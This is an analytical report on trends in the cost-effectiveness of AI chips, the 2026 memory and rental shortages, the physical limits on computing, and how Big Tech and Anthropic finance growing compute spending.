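Weighting speed by the number of bits works well if halving the bits doubles the speed, because a chip then gets the same score in every format. This is usually true, but Del Sozzo and colleagues note an exception. Nvidia's B300, the chip in GB300 systems, performs about 14,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second but only 4,500 trillion 8-bit ones, so its weighted score is 56,000 for 4-bit and 36,000 for 8-bit.

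Epoch AI's score for the GB300 appears to be based on its 4-bit speed. At the estimated price of about $43,000, a performance per dollar of 2.33 implies a score of about 61,000. This matches the 4-bit speed, since the chip runs about 10% faster in a GB300 system than on its own. With 8-bit numbers, the GB300's performance per dollar would be only about 1.5. The GB300 would then be a worse buy than the GB200, which is about as fast in that format and costs less.

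The GB300 received more than half of all spending at the end of 2025, so using its 8-bit speed lowers the final average from 2.32 to 1.89. The fitted line then rises by about 40% a year instead of 49%, and growth between the end points falls from 40% to 30%.

A forecast of compute in H100-equivalents should use the lower rate, since that unit is based on 8-bit speed. While spending grows by 70% a year, this correction only lengthens the doubling time of compute from 8.9 to 9.6 months. It matters more if spending slows and price-performance supplies most of the growth.

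Whether 4-bit speed is useful depends on the workload. *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that training often used a more precise number format than the fastest one available, because low precision can make a model less accurate.

### Uncertain chip prices

Large buyers negotiate prices privately, so Epoch AI estimates them from press reports, analysts' figures and executives' statements. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company had sold four million H100s and H200s outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI's estimate of the revenue from these chips suggests a price of about $30,000 each. The two prices may differ because Huang's figures were rounded.

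The growth rate depends most on the early prices. The study uses $30,000 per H100 for 2023, while the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about $24,000 in May 2023. If the lower price is right, buyers were already getting more for their money at the start, so growth between the end points falls from 40% to 35% a year. The study's 90% interval comes from resampling the data and probably doesn't cover a pricing error that affects several quarters at once.

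Google and Amazon design many of their own chips, so Epoch AI counts these chips at what the companies pay their manufacturing partners. It estimates that Google pays Broadcom, which oversees production, about $4,100 for a TPU v6e, and that a Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000. Prices for Nvidia's chips, by contrast, include Nvidia's gross margin of about 75%.

Much of the apparent advantage of Google's chip comes from this difference. At Epoch AI's prices, a dollar spent on the TPU v6e buys 3.3 times as much performance as a dollar spent on the GB200. The TPU costs about $1,750 to make and has 93% of an H100's performance. Nvidia's B200, the chip in GB200 systems, costs about $6,400 to make and has about 2.3 times an H100's performance. Per dollar of production cost, the TPU therefore provides only about 1.5 times as much performance as the B200.

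Google saves money when it buys a TPU instead of a GB300, and the study correctly counts that saving. A customer who rents the TPU from Google may get little of it, because the rent includes Google's margin. Average performance per dollar can also rise without any chip improving. It would have risen by 15% if buyers had moved 10% of their spending in the last quarter of 2025 from the GB300 to the TPU v6e.

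### Servers, electricity and rents

The 2026 study uses only the price of the chip or the module that holds it. Another series from Epoch AI divides the launch price of a complete Nvidia server by its eight GPUs, so its price per GPU includes the other components and the links between them. It also adjusts for inflation with a price index for the data industry instead of consumer prices.

Using server prices instead of chip prices can change the result considerably. A server with eight A100s cost $199,000 in 2020, or about $25,000 per GPU. A comparable H100 server cost about $34,000 per GPU in 2023, but each GPU was about 3.1 times as fast, so performance per dollar rose 2.3-fold. The H100 was only 27% more cost-effective than the A100 in early 2023 by the chip prices in the 2026 study, because the A100's price had fallen to about $12,000.

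Price series also tend to leave out running costs. Our World in Data warns that its figures exclude electricity, cooling and infrastructure. Leaving out electricity affects the level of costs more than their growth. Epoch AI finds that chips' energy efficiency and price-performance have improved at about the same rate, so a dollar spent on chips still buys hardware that draws about the same power. If electricity prices are stable, power adds a roughly constant percentage to the price of the chips.

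Rents include these running costs, but they also depend on demand. For chips with no sale price, *Trends in machine learning hardware* used Google Cloud's rents and assumed that Google kept 40% of the rent as profit. If a shortage raises rents, as happened in early 2026, this method wrongly shows the chip itself becoming less cost-effective.

### Peak speed and useful work

Every series described here uses peak speeds from specification sheets. In practice, training reaches 20% to 70% of that peak, according to *Trends in machine learning hardware*. Using peak speeds misstates the growth rate only if this percentage, called utilisation, changes over time. For example, if peak performance per dollar tripled while utilisation fell from 50% to 40%, useful work per dollar would rise only 2.4-fold.

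Memory is one reason for such a change. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the amount of memory per dollar grew by 9.0% a year, and the speed at which chips can move data to and from memory, per dollar, by 7.8% a year. At 7.8% a year, the cost of work limited by memory speed takes about nine years to halve, whereas the cost of work limited by 16-bit arithmetic halved in about two.

Better system design can also make useful work grow faster than peak speed. For example, an Epoch AI index that includes memory and communication between chips shows that the world's capacity to run AI agents has grown faster than its 8-bit computing capacity. A forecast based on peak speed alone would have been too low for this kind of work.

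### Reconciling 30%, 40% and 49%

The main estimates measure different things:

| Estimate | Hardware and period | Price | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbhahn and Besiroglu | 470 GPUs, 32-bit, 2006–2021 | Single GPU | 33% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 102 Nvidia GPUs, 32-bit, 2007–2025 | GPU at release, nominal | 31% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | The same GPUs, 16-bit | GPU at release, nominal | 41% |
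| Epoch AI | Chips sold, 2023–2025 | Chip, constant dollars | 49% |
| Epoch AI, with 8-bit speed for the GB300 | Chips sold, 2023–2025 | Chip, constant dollars | about 40% |

Most of the difference between 30% and 40% comes from the number format. Del Sozzo and colleagues used the same GPUs and prices for both of their rates, and switching from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers added almost ten percentage points.

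The best-known estimate, 30% a year, comes from *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (Rahman, 2024), which Epoch AI published in October 2024. Blackwell chips began shipping in volume only in the following months, so that estimate could not include the jump in 2025. The later estimate of 49% covers only three years and gives that jump a lot of weight.

Inflation explains little. Del Sozzo and colleagues used nominal prices. If general inflation averaged 2.5% a year, their 16-bit rate would be about 44% in constant dollars. Their rate with sparsity, 49.7%, is close to Epoch AI's 49% only by coincidence, because Epoch AI measured a much shorter period and weighted chips by spending.

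Comparing chips nine years apart reduces the influence of any one generation. Epoch AI finds that, after adjusting for inflation, the GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 from 2016, a gain of 49% a year. Using the GB300's 8-bit speed instead lowers the gain to about 24-fold, or 42% a year.

For chips alone, 40% a year is therefore a better starting point than 49% unless the work can use 4-bit arithmetic. At that rate, performance per dollar doubles about every two years. It has improved more slowly for whole machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* gives annual growth factors of 2.5 for speed and 1.9 for cost, which imply a gain in performance per dollar of 32% a year. Its rounded doubling times, nine months for speed and one year for cost, imply 26%. A rate close to 30% is more suitable for spending forecasts that include servers and networks.

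## Can AI hardware keep getting cheaper?

AI hardware can still become much cheaper, but some of the changes behind its past gains can't be repeated. A forecaster who extends a rate of 30% to 50% a year therefore needs to know where the gains came from. Shortages can also raise prices for several years, as they did in 2026.

### Where past gains came from

Epoch AI lists three main advances in AI chips: better designs, denser transistors and support for numbers with fewer bits. It doesn't estimate how much each contributed, but comparing Nvidia's P100 from 2016 with its H100 from 2022 gives a rough split. The H100 using 8-bit numbers is about 102 times as fast as the P100 using 16-bit numbers.

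The P100 has 15.3 billion transistors and the H100 has 80 billion, or 5.2 times as many. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles the speed. These two changes explain a factor of about 10.5. The remaining factor of 9.8 came from design changes, mainly tensor cores, and from higher clock speeds. But the H100 also cost six times as much:

| Source of the gain | Speed | Speed per dollar |
|---|---|---|
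| More transistors, and the higher price | 5.2 | 0.9 |
| Numbers with half as many bits | 2 | 2 |
| Design changes and clock speed | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Total | 102 | 17 |

Buyers paid $373 per billion transistors in 2016 and $425 in 2022, so the gain in speed per dollar did not come from cheaper transistors. These prices include memory and Nvidia's profit, so manufacturing costs per transistor may still have fallen. Separating the contribution of transistors from that of tensor cores is also somewhat artificial, since Nvidia needed the extra transistors to build the tensor cores.

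### Which gains can happen again

Chip makers can still fit more transistors on a chip. This lowers the cost of computation only if the number of transistors rises faster than the price of the chip, which did not happen between the P100 and the H100.

Design changes are harder to predict. Tensor cores helped so much because earlier chips did their arithmetic on general-purpose circuits. Today's AI chips already devote most of their arithmetic to multiplying blocks of numbers, so a similar change would improve them less. Designers could build chips for one type of model, but those chips would lose much of their value if developers switched to another.

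Gains from smaller number formats have the clearest limit. Epoch AI sees "little or no room to shrink further" now that AI chips can use 4-bit numbers. Even if developers could use single-bit numbers, halving the format twice more would make chips only four times as fast. That is about four years of progress at 40% a year.

Larger production volumes spread the cost of designing a chip over more units, but the savings soon become small. A $1 billion design adds $10,000 to the cost of each chip if the company makes 100,000 of them, $1,000 if it makes a million, and $100 if it makes ten million. These savings also depend on growing sales, so they would shrink if spending stopped rising.

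Lower profit margins could also make chips cheaper, though only once. Buyers spent about $196 billion on AI chips in 2025, according to Epoch AI's quarterly figures. The components of chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon cost about $52 billion. If every chip had sold for the cost of its components, a dollar would have bought up to 3.8 times as much computing performance. The actual gain would be smaller, because the difference between the two totals also pays for research and for Chinese chips that the component figure leaves out.

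### Memory costs

AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data quickly. Epoch AI estimates that memory made up 63% of AI chips' component costs at the end of 2025, up from 52% in early 2024. Accounting for uncertainty in the costs of all components, the estimates range from 54% to 73% for the end of 2025 and from 42% to 62% for early 2024, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

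Memory's share rose partly because each chip now has more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, compared with 141 on the H200, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). High-bandwidth memory (HBM) accounted for about $20 billion of the $30 billion increase in component spending between 2024 and 2025.

These figures end before the steepest price rises. The contract price of a common type of ordinary computer memory rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Team Group CEO warns memory crisis could reach point*. HBM and ordinary memory compete for the same factory capacity, as Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* explains. A Samsung executive expected HBM to take up nearly 30% of memory production in 2027, up from 20% a year earlier.

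More expensive memory has a limited effect on the price of the average AI chip, because components made up only about 27% of spending on chips in 2025. If memory is 63% of component spending, doubling its price adds 17% to the price of a chip, assuming sellers pass on only the extra cost. This would offset about six months of progress at 40% a year.

Chips sold near cost are more exposed to rising memory prices. Epoch AI estimates that components make up about 43% of what Google pays for a TPU v6e. If memory's share of that component cost is also 63%, doubling the price of memory would raise what Google pays by 27%. That could reduce Google's price advantage over Nvidia.

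### Rental prices in 2026

The price of a one-year H100 rental contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. The price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows that similar contracts last cost that much in the second quarter of 2024, so the five-month rise reversed about a year and a half of decline.

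SemiAnalysis' broader index, which combines several kinds of rental, only fell from $2.84 in October to $2.80 in March, although on-demand H100s had been sold out since February. A flat index doesn't show when customers can't get chips at the advertised price.

By May, rents had risen about 30% that year, according to Epoch AI. By late October, rents for the newer H200 and B200 chips were up 160% and 120% since January, while H100 rents were up 35%, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. The October figures come from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which used data from the trading platform Ornn.

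H100 rental prices were volatile, and measures of them differed. In mid-October, one index of transactions stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Estimates of how much rental prices have risen can therefore depend on whether they use advertised or transaction prices.

Owners of newer chips also kept most of the benefit of better hardware. In early September, a B200 rented for $6.75 an hour and an H100 for $3.28 (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*). The B200 has about 2.3 times the H100's 8-bit speed but cost 2.06 times as much to rent, so a customer who switched got only 12% more performance per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that a company that bought a GB200 instead of an H100 in 2025 got 76% more performance per dollar.

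### Spending more without getting more compute

When chips are scarce, buyers can spend more and get little extra compute because they bid up the price. How much they get depends on the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which supply grows when the price rises by 1%. Let *e* be this elasticity. If spending grows by a factor *s* and technology stays the same, then:

**growth of compute = s^(e / (1 + e))**

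**growth of price = s^(1 / (1 + e))**

The two factors multiply to *s*, as they must. For a doubling of spending, they are:

| Elasticity of supply | Growth of compute | Growth of price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed supply) | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.26 | 1.59 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 1.74 | 1.15 |

Elasticity is low at first because new factories take years to build, but it rises as high prices fund more production. Epoch AI reports that customers have offered to finance new production lines for SK Hynix, one of the three main HBM makers.

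The component that limits supply can also change. In late 2024, chip designers were short of advanced packaging, which joins memory and processors. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most AI chips, expanded its packaging capacity in 2025, and memory became the main limit. Processors were easier to get because AI chips used only about 11% of the world's most advanced processor manufacturing capacity, so AI companies could outbid phone makers for more of it.

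The shortage had not clearly slowed growth in chip sales by mid-2026. Higher rents raised the profits of companies that already owned chips, and buyers kept installing new ones.

### How long the memory shortage could last

Memory makers predict the longest shortage. SK Hynix expects 2027 to be the worst year and the shortage to last until 2030 (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*). Micron expects supply to tighten through 2028 and has already committed most of its 2027 output (Swain, 2026, *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says*). Team Group, which sells memory products, doesn't expect supply to match demand before late 2028 (Herbst, 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*).

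The market research firm TrendForce expects the memory shortage to ease sooner, with prices stabilising in the second half of 2027 and falling in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim*. High prices have already reduced demand for consumer electronics, and new memory factories should open by 2028. *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) describes investors' concern that these factories could produce too much memory.

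The companies making these forecasts benefit if customers believe them, because customers who fear a long shortage are more likely to accept high prices. The chief executive of the computer maker Acer has accused suppliers of exaggerating the shortage, but Acer buys memory and would benefit if prices fell. Micron's committed output is stronger evidence about 2027 than any company's prediction is about 2030.

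For a ten-year forecast, the date matters less than the shortage being temporary. If prices double and later return to their old level, the long-run trend is unchanged.

### Competition and new chips

Until recently, Google and Amazon kept their cheaper chips for their own data centres, but Google and its partner Broadcom have begun selling TPUs directly to other companies. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second, according to Epoch AI.

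Competition could force Nvidia to lower its prices. Its gross margin is about 75%, so a chip that costs $25 to make sells for $100. At a 50% margin, the same chip would sell for $50, and each dollar would buy twice as much performance. But Google and Amazon need the same scarce high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Nvidia. The three companies and AMD bought nearly all the world's HBM in the second half of 2025. As long as every chip supplier can sell all it makes, Nvidia has little reason to cut prices.

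Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, uses TSMC's denser 3-nanometre manufacturing process. If Rubin chips reached the market in volume 18 months after the GB300 and cost 50% more, they would have to be about 2.5 times as fast to keep price-performance growing by 40% a year. Phone makers also use the 3-nanometre process, so processor supply could become a more serious limit.

### Gains that peak speed misses

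As an AI agent works through a long task, the model has to keep information about the earlier steps in memory. SemiAnalysis explains that long conversations use so much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that operators have to move some of this data to slower memory. A chip with more memory can serve more agents at once, even if it does arithmetic no faster.

This helps explain why Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. If spending rose by 70% that year, capacity per dollar grew 2.7-fold for agents and 1.5-fold for 8-bit arithmetic. Some of what buyers spent on extra memory therefore improved performance in ways that peak speed doesn't measure.

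A gain this large may not last, because it comes from a single year in which buyers moved to systems with much more memory and faster links between chips. It also doesn't increase the FLOP available for training. Even with these gains, demand may outgrow supply. Epoch AI warns in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that a shortage for long agent tasks is probably near and would raise the price of using the best models. Everyday users could switch to smaller models, which are improving quickly.

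### Physical limits

The cost of electricity limits how cheap computation can become. A chip that draws 1,000 watts uses about $700 of electricity a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the chip costs $35,000 and lasts five years, the hardware adds $7,000 a year. Even if the chip were free, the total yearly cost would fall only 11-fold. Any further reduction would require cheaper electricity or more efficient chips.

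The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat:

**minimum energy per bit = kT ln 2**

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and *T* is the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature, the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Nvidia's B200 uses about 2.2 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each 8-bit operation, or 77 million times the minimum.

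Ordinary chips cannot close most of that gap, because each operation switches many transistors and random heat can flip a transistor by accident. If an operation needs 1,000 transistor switches, a B200 would make about 1.4 × 10²⁶ of them a year. The chance that heat causes an error in one switch is roughly e^(−*E*/*kT*), where *E* is the energy that switch uses. To keep errors below one a year, *E* must be about 60*kT*, which gives a minimum of 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules per operation.

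By this estimate, chips could become about 900 times as efficient as the B200. Moving data through wires also takes energy, so the practical limit is probably lower. Epoch AI puts recent efficiency gains at 40% a year but also gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which corresponds to 29% a year. At 30% a year, chips would reach the 900-fold limit in 26 years. If the limit were 90-fold, they would reach it in 17 years.

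Transistor size could become a problem sooner. Despite its name, the 3-nanometre process places transistor gates about 48 nanometres apart. Halving this distance three times would leave 6 nanometres, or about 25 silicon atoms, for each transistor. If transistors shrank equally in the other dimension, chips would hold 64 times as many of them. That is six doublings, or 12 years of progress if the transistor count doubles every two years.

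Manufacturers could then stack transistors in layers, but each layer would add manufacturing steps and heat, and stacking wouldn't reduce the energy that a transistor uses. Without a new kind of computer, both limits make Cotra's assumed million-fold improvement in compute per dollar difficult to reach. One candidate is reversible computing, which avoids Landauer's limit by not erasing information but needs more operations to do the same work.

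### Has progress been faster than exponential?

Some forecasters expect new technologies to overcome such limits because this has happened before. The inventor Ray Kurzweil plotted the computing speed that $1,000 could buy from 1900 onwards. Computing moved from mechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and the doubling time became shorter. On this view, a trend fitted only to recent GPUs is too slow because it covers one maturing technology and leaves out the next.

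Extending Kurzweil's curve to 2023 gives a doubling time of about 0.93 years, compared with two to three years in most studies of GPUs. By 2030, computation would become roughly 1,000 times cheaper on this curve but only about ten times cheaper on an ordinary exponential trend.

A 1,000-fold gain in seven years requires almost ten doublings. If the doubling time starts at 0.93 years, it has to shrink by about 7% a year to produce that many. Price-performance would then double every six and a half months in 2030 and every three months in 2040.

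No agreed theory explains the curve, and small changes in the fit can greatly alter the forecast. The machines on it also did very different kinds of arithmetic. A series built from each period's successful technologies makes progress look smoother than it did at the time, when people didn't know which technology would come next.

Supporters reply that people have often wrongly predicted the end of progress in computing. They also point out that competition and mass production can lower chip prices even if chips stop getting faster. But even if sellers gave up all their profit, compute per dollar would rise at most about fourfold, far less than the 1,000-fold gain on the curve.

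Data since 2023 fit the slower trend better. With a doubling time of 0.93 years, price-performance would have risen almost eightfold between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, but Epoch AI's average for chips sold rose about 2.5-fold. Kurzweil's curve follows the best machines rather than the average purchase, but the best value in Epoch AI's data also stagnated. Google's TPU v6e had the highest performance per dollar when it appeared in the third quarter of 2024, and it still led at the end of 2025. On the faster curve, a chip with 2.5 times its performance per dollar would have appeared by then.

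## How much further can spending grow?

The largest buyers of AI hardware now spend more cash than their businesses generate, so further growth depends on lenders and shareholders. These investors have supplied plenty of money so far, but AI companies will need revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars a year to repay them. Even with that revenue, the size of the economy limits how long spending can grow at 70% a year. At that rate, spending would reach 5% of world output in early 2030.

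### Cash flow

Operating cash flow is the cash a company's business generates before capital expenditure (capex), and free cash flow is what remains after capex. In June 2026, Epoch AI fitted trends to the combined accounts of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle since the second quarter of 2023. Capex had grown by about 70% a year and operating cash flow by 23%. If both trends continued, capex would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Other reasonable fits to the cash-flow trend moved that date by about three months.

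The forecast was accurate. The five companies spent $230 billion on capex in the third quarter and generated $199 billion in cash, according to Binance Research figures in CryptoPotato's *Big Tech Spent $230B on AI* (2026). That is a weak source, but a Reuters analysis of company accounts also found that capex exceeded operating cash flow, by $556.9 billion to $542.9 billion, over the first nine months of 2026 (Murugaboopathy, 2026, *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years*). Capex had not exceeded cash flow before in data going back to 2011. Together, the figures imply that the companies still had a surplus of about $18 billion in the first half of the year.

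Alphabet and Meta ran out of free cash flow sooner than Epoch AI had projected. The quarterly figures for the first four companies in this table come from 王 (2026), in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, and Oracle's is the five-company total minus the other four:

| Company | When capex would overtake cash flow, by Epoch AI's trends | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Mid-2026 | −$33.5 billion |
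| Alphabet | First quarter of 2027 | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | Third quarter of 2027 | −$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | Third quarter of 2028 | $18.6 billion |
| Oracle | Before June 2026 | about −$6 billion |

Some of the shortfall was temporary. Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion fine to the European Union and built up a stock of TPUs to sell, although its free cash flow would have been negative even without the fine. Amazon collects much of its cash in the fourth quarter, so the five companies could briefly return to a surplus. But over a full year, which removes the seasonal effect, Amazon's free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to −$42.4 billion.

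A profitable company can have negative free cash flow because it pays for a data centre upfront but deducts the cost from its profits over many years. All five companies were profitable when Epoch AI made its forecast, and Meta still has more than $82 billion in cash and securities, according to *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026).

The companies first made room for capex by buying back fewer of their own shares. Murugaboopathy reports that buybacks fell from $81.8 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to $13.6 billion in the same months of 2026, so there is little left to cut. If the companies had also stopped paying dividends, they would have saved $50.6 billion in total, or 9% of their capex.

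### Borrowing and selling shares

Companies have started to fill the gap with large amounts of outside money. In the third quarter, Amazon raised $48.1 billion of long-term debt, while Alphabet raised about $29 billion from debt and $12.4 billion from share sales. Meta plans to sell securities worth $95 billion with support from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times. By mid-October, AI-related dollar bond sales had reached about $419 billion, around 90% more than in all of 2025, according to CryptoPotato.

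The amount that companies need grows much faster than capex itself. Suppose capex and operating cash flow both start at $750 billion, roughly their level in 2026. If capex then grows by 70% a year and cash flow by 29%, its rate in the first nine months of 2026, the gap becomes:

| Years later | Capex | Operating cash flow | Outside money needed | Share of capex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,275 billion | $968 billion | $307 billion | 24% |
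| 2 | $2,168 billion | $1,248 billion | $919 billion | 42% |
| 3 | $3,685 billion | $1,610 billion | $2,075 billion | 56% |

Investors could probably cover the first year's gap, which is smaller than 2026's AI-related bond sales. The third year's gap is about five times as large as those sales, so by then either cash flow would have to grow much faster or capex would have to grow more slowly. According to 王, the credit rating agency S&P Global similarly forecasts negative free cash flow for the five companies and SpaceX in 2026 and 2027, with a recovery only by 2029.

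Shareholders have become more cautious. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 12% the day after its third-quarter results, their largest one-day fall, and Meta's fell by 7%. Capex was only one reason, as Google's advertising revenue was also lower than investors expected and Meta had legal costs of $9.9 billion. But whatever the cause, lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money by issuing new shares.

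### How investors financed Anthropic's chips

Frontier developers depend even more on outside money because their spending is so large compared with their income. In November 2025, Anthropic announced a $50 billion computing project when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces almost $50 billion of debt behind that project, with $34.5 billion for chips and about $15.2 billion for data centres.

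Anthropic did not borrow the $34.5 billion itself. The deal works as follows:

1. Anthropic agrees to lease more than one gigawatt of Google's TPU systems for five years.
2. A company created for the deal, AI XPV Platform, borrows from investors led by funds of the asset manager Apollo.
3. AI XPV Platform buys the systems and leases them to Anthropic. It receives the loan in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, with around $24 billion due by the summer of 2027.
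4. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and gradually repay the debt.

The equipment serves as collateral, which lenders can sell if Anthropic stops paying. Broadcom, which earns money from each TPU, also promises to cover part of any loss on $30 billion of the debt. The lenders fall into three groups with different protection:

| Debt | Amount | Interest | Broadcom's support | Order of repayment |
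|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | Yes | Before B |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes | Before B |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No | Last |

Broadcom's promise makes the loan cheaper. The A2 lenders charge 2.75 percentage points less interest than the B lenders, which saves up to $660 million a year on $24 billion. Part of the lower rate reflects the fact that the A2 lenders are repaid first, so Broadcom's support is worth less than the full saving to Anthropic.

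The data-centre loans follow the same pattern. Developers at five American sites borrowed about $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. Fluidstack, a cloud company, will rent the buildings and supply the capacity to Anthropic. Google promises to cover part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying rent. TeraWulf, the developer of the Lake Mariner site, borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75% and must cover any construction cost overruns. That rate is fairly high for a loan with Google's support, perhaps because lenders worry about construction delays and the limits of Google's promise.

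### What happens if Anthropic can't pay

If Anthropic stopped paying for the chips, Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange to sell the equipment. The A1 and A2 lenders would receive the proceeds first, and Broadcom would make up what they were still owed, to a reported maximum of $29 billion. The B lenders would get only what remained after the others had been repaid in full. If the whole $34.5 billion were outstanding, the losses would be:

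| Equipment sells for | Broadcom pays | B lenders lose |
|---|---|---|
| $32 billion | Nothing | $2.5 billion |
| $20 billion | $10 billion | $4.5 billion |
| $10 billion | $20 billion | $4.5 billion |

The A1 and A2 lenders would lose money only if the equipment sold for less than $1 billion or Broadcom couldn't pay. Actual losses would probably be smaller, since Anthropic repays some of the debt before the last equipment arrives.

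Fluidstack, which rents the data centres, would lose its customer and might miss its rent payments. At Lake Mariner, Google could then pay the rent and take over the lease, or pay to end the lease, in which case the money would go towards the debt. Lenders would still have the buildings, but their value would depend on finding another tenant.

These promises move the risk to larger companies without removing it. A fall in demand for AI could reduce Anthropic's revenue and the resale value of TPUs at the same time. Broadcom would then have to pay lenders while losing its biggest source of AI income, since it expects Anthropic to be its largest compute customer in 2027 (TradingPedia, *Broadcom Lines Up $42B in Chip Financing for Anthropic*, 2026).

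### Is finance the immediate limit?

Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to limit frontier compute in the near term. Investors arranged much of the debt before Anthropic's revenue jumped in 2026, and they lent $4.5 billion of it without Broadcom's support. Broadcom, Apollo and the investment firm Blackstone describe the chip loan as the first in a programme that could finance more than 20 gigawatts by 2028 for Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Each successful deal would give lenders more evidence about the risks.

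Anthropic has since raised much more. Its stock market listing in November 2026 brought in a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). About $79.4 billion goes to the company and the rest to existing shareholders, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The company's share would cover two years of compute spending at the third-quarter rate, or about eleven months if that spending kept quadrupling each year.

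Supplier support may not grow as easily. At the first deal's price per gigawatt, 20 gigawatts of chips would require almost $700 billion. If Broadcom guaranteed the same share of that amount, its guarantees would approach $600 billion, although they would shrink as customers paid. Broadcom expects AI chip revenue of $230 billion in its 2028 financial year, so lenders might doubt that it could pay if several customers failed at once.

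Broadcom has also promised Anthropic that it will provide or arrange up to $42 billion towards a separate TPU lease, which costs $125.2 billion over five years, according to TradingPedia. Anthropic would borrow the money through notes that can convert into its shares. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the interest is added to the debt rather than paid in cash. If Anthropic borrowed the full amount at once and repaid it after five years, it would owe about $65 billion.

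Epoch AI's conclusion is convincing for the next year or two. Anthropic's case is weaker evidence about later years because its revenue grew more than fivefold between the end of 2025 and May 2026, and lenders have not yet had to deal with a frontier developer whose revenue falls short.

### The revenue needed to repay investors

Revenue has grown faster than capex so far. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later, and that Anthropic's reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026. The two companies' combined revenue tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and grew another 3.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026. The combined total is somewhat inflated because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its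 own share.

Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth then slowed from 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third, when revenue reached $17 billion, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. At 47% a quarter, revenue would still grow 4.6-fold a year, slightly faster than Anthropic's compute spending. Lower prices reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Anthropic also made an operating loss of $567 million, mainly because it had to buy expensive short-term compute.

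You and Bye consider two explanations for the surge earlier in 2026. Coding agents may have become good enough for many companies to adopt at once, as happened with ChatGPT in 2023, in which case growth would slow once most of the likely customers had signed up. Alternatively, each improvement in AI could open up a new kind of work, so one surge would follow another.

Anthropic has promised payments of $895.4 billion that run until 2045, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). In the third quarter, it brought in about $1.70 of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute. At that ratio, it would need $1.5 trillion of revenue over the life of the contracts. If all the payments fell within ten years, the required revenue would average about $150 billion a year, compared with $68 billion at its third-quarter rate. Understanding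 AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) similarly concludes that annual revenue must rise to hundreds of billions of dollars.

Anthropic could survive a bad year. If its revenue stopped growing, the $70 billion due to suppliers within 12 months would use up all its revenue. But the company had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit at the end of September, before it sold shares. It can also leave some contracts early. For example, either side can cancel its $1.25 billion-a-month agreement with SpaceX on 90 days' notice, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

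Anthropic's shareholders expect more than enough revenue to pay its suppliers. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, calculated that Anthropic's earlier valuation of $965 billion implied revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. Anthropic would reach that range if its revenue grew by 52% to 62% a year from the third quarter of 2026, much slower than its growth so far. The listing valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, so its new shareholders need either more revenue or higher profit margins.

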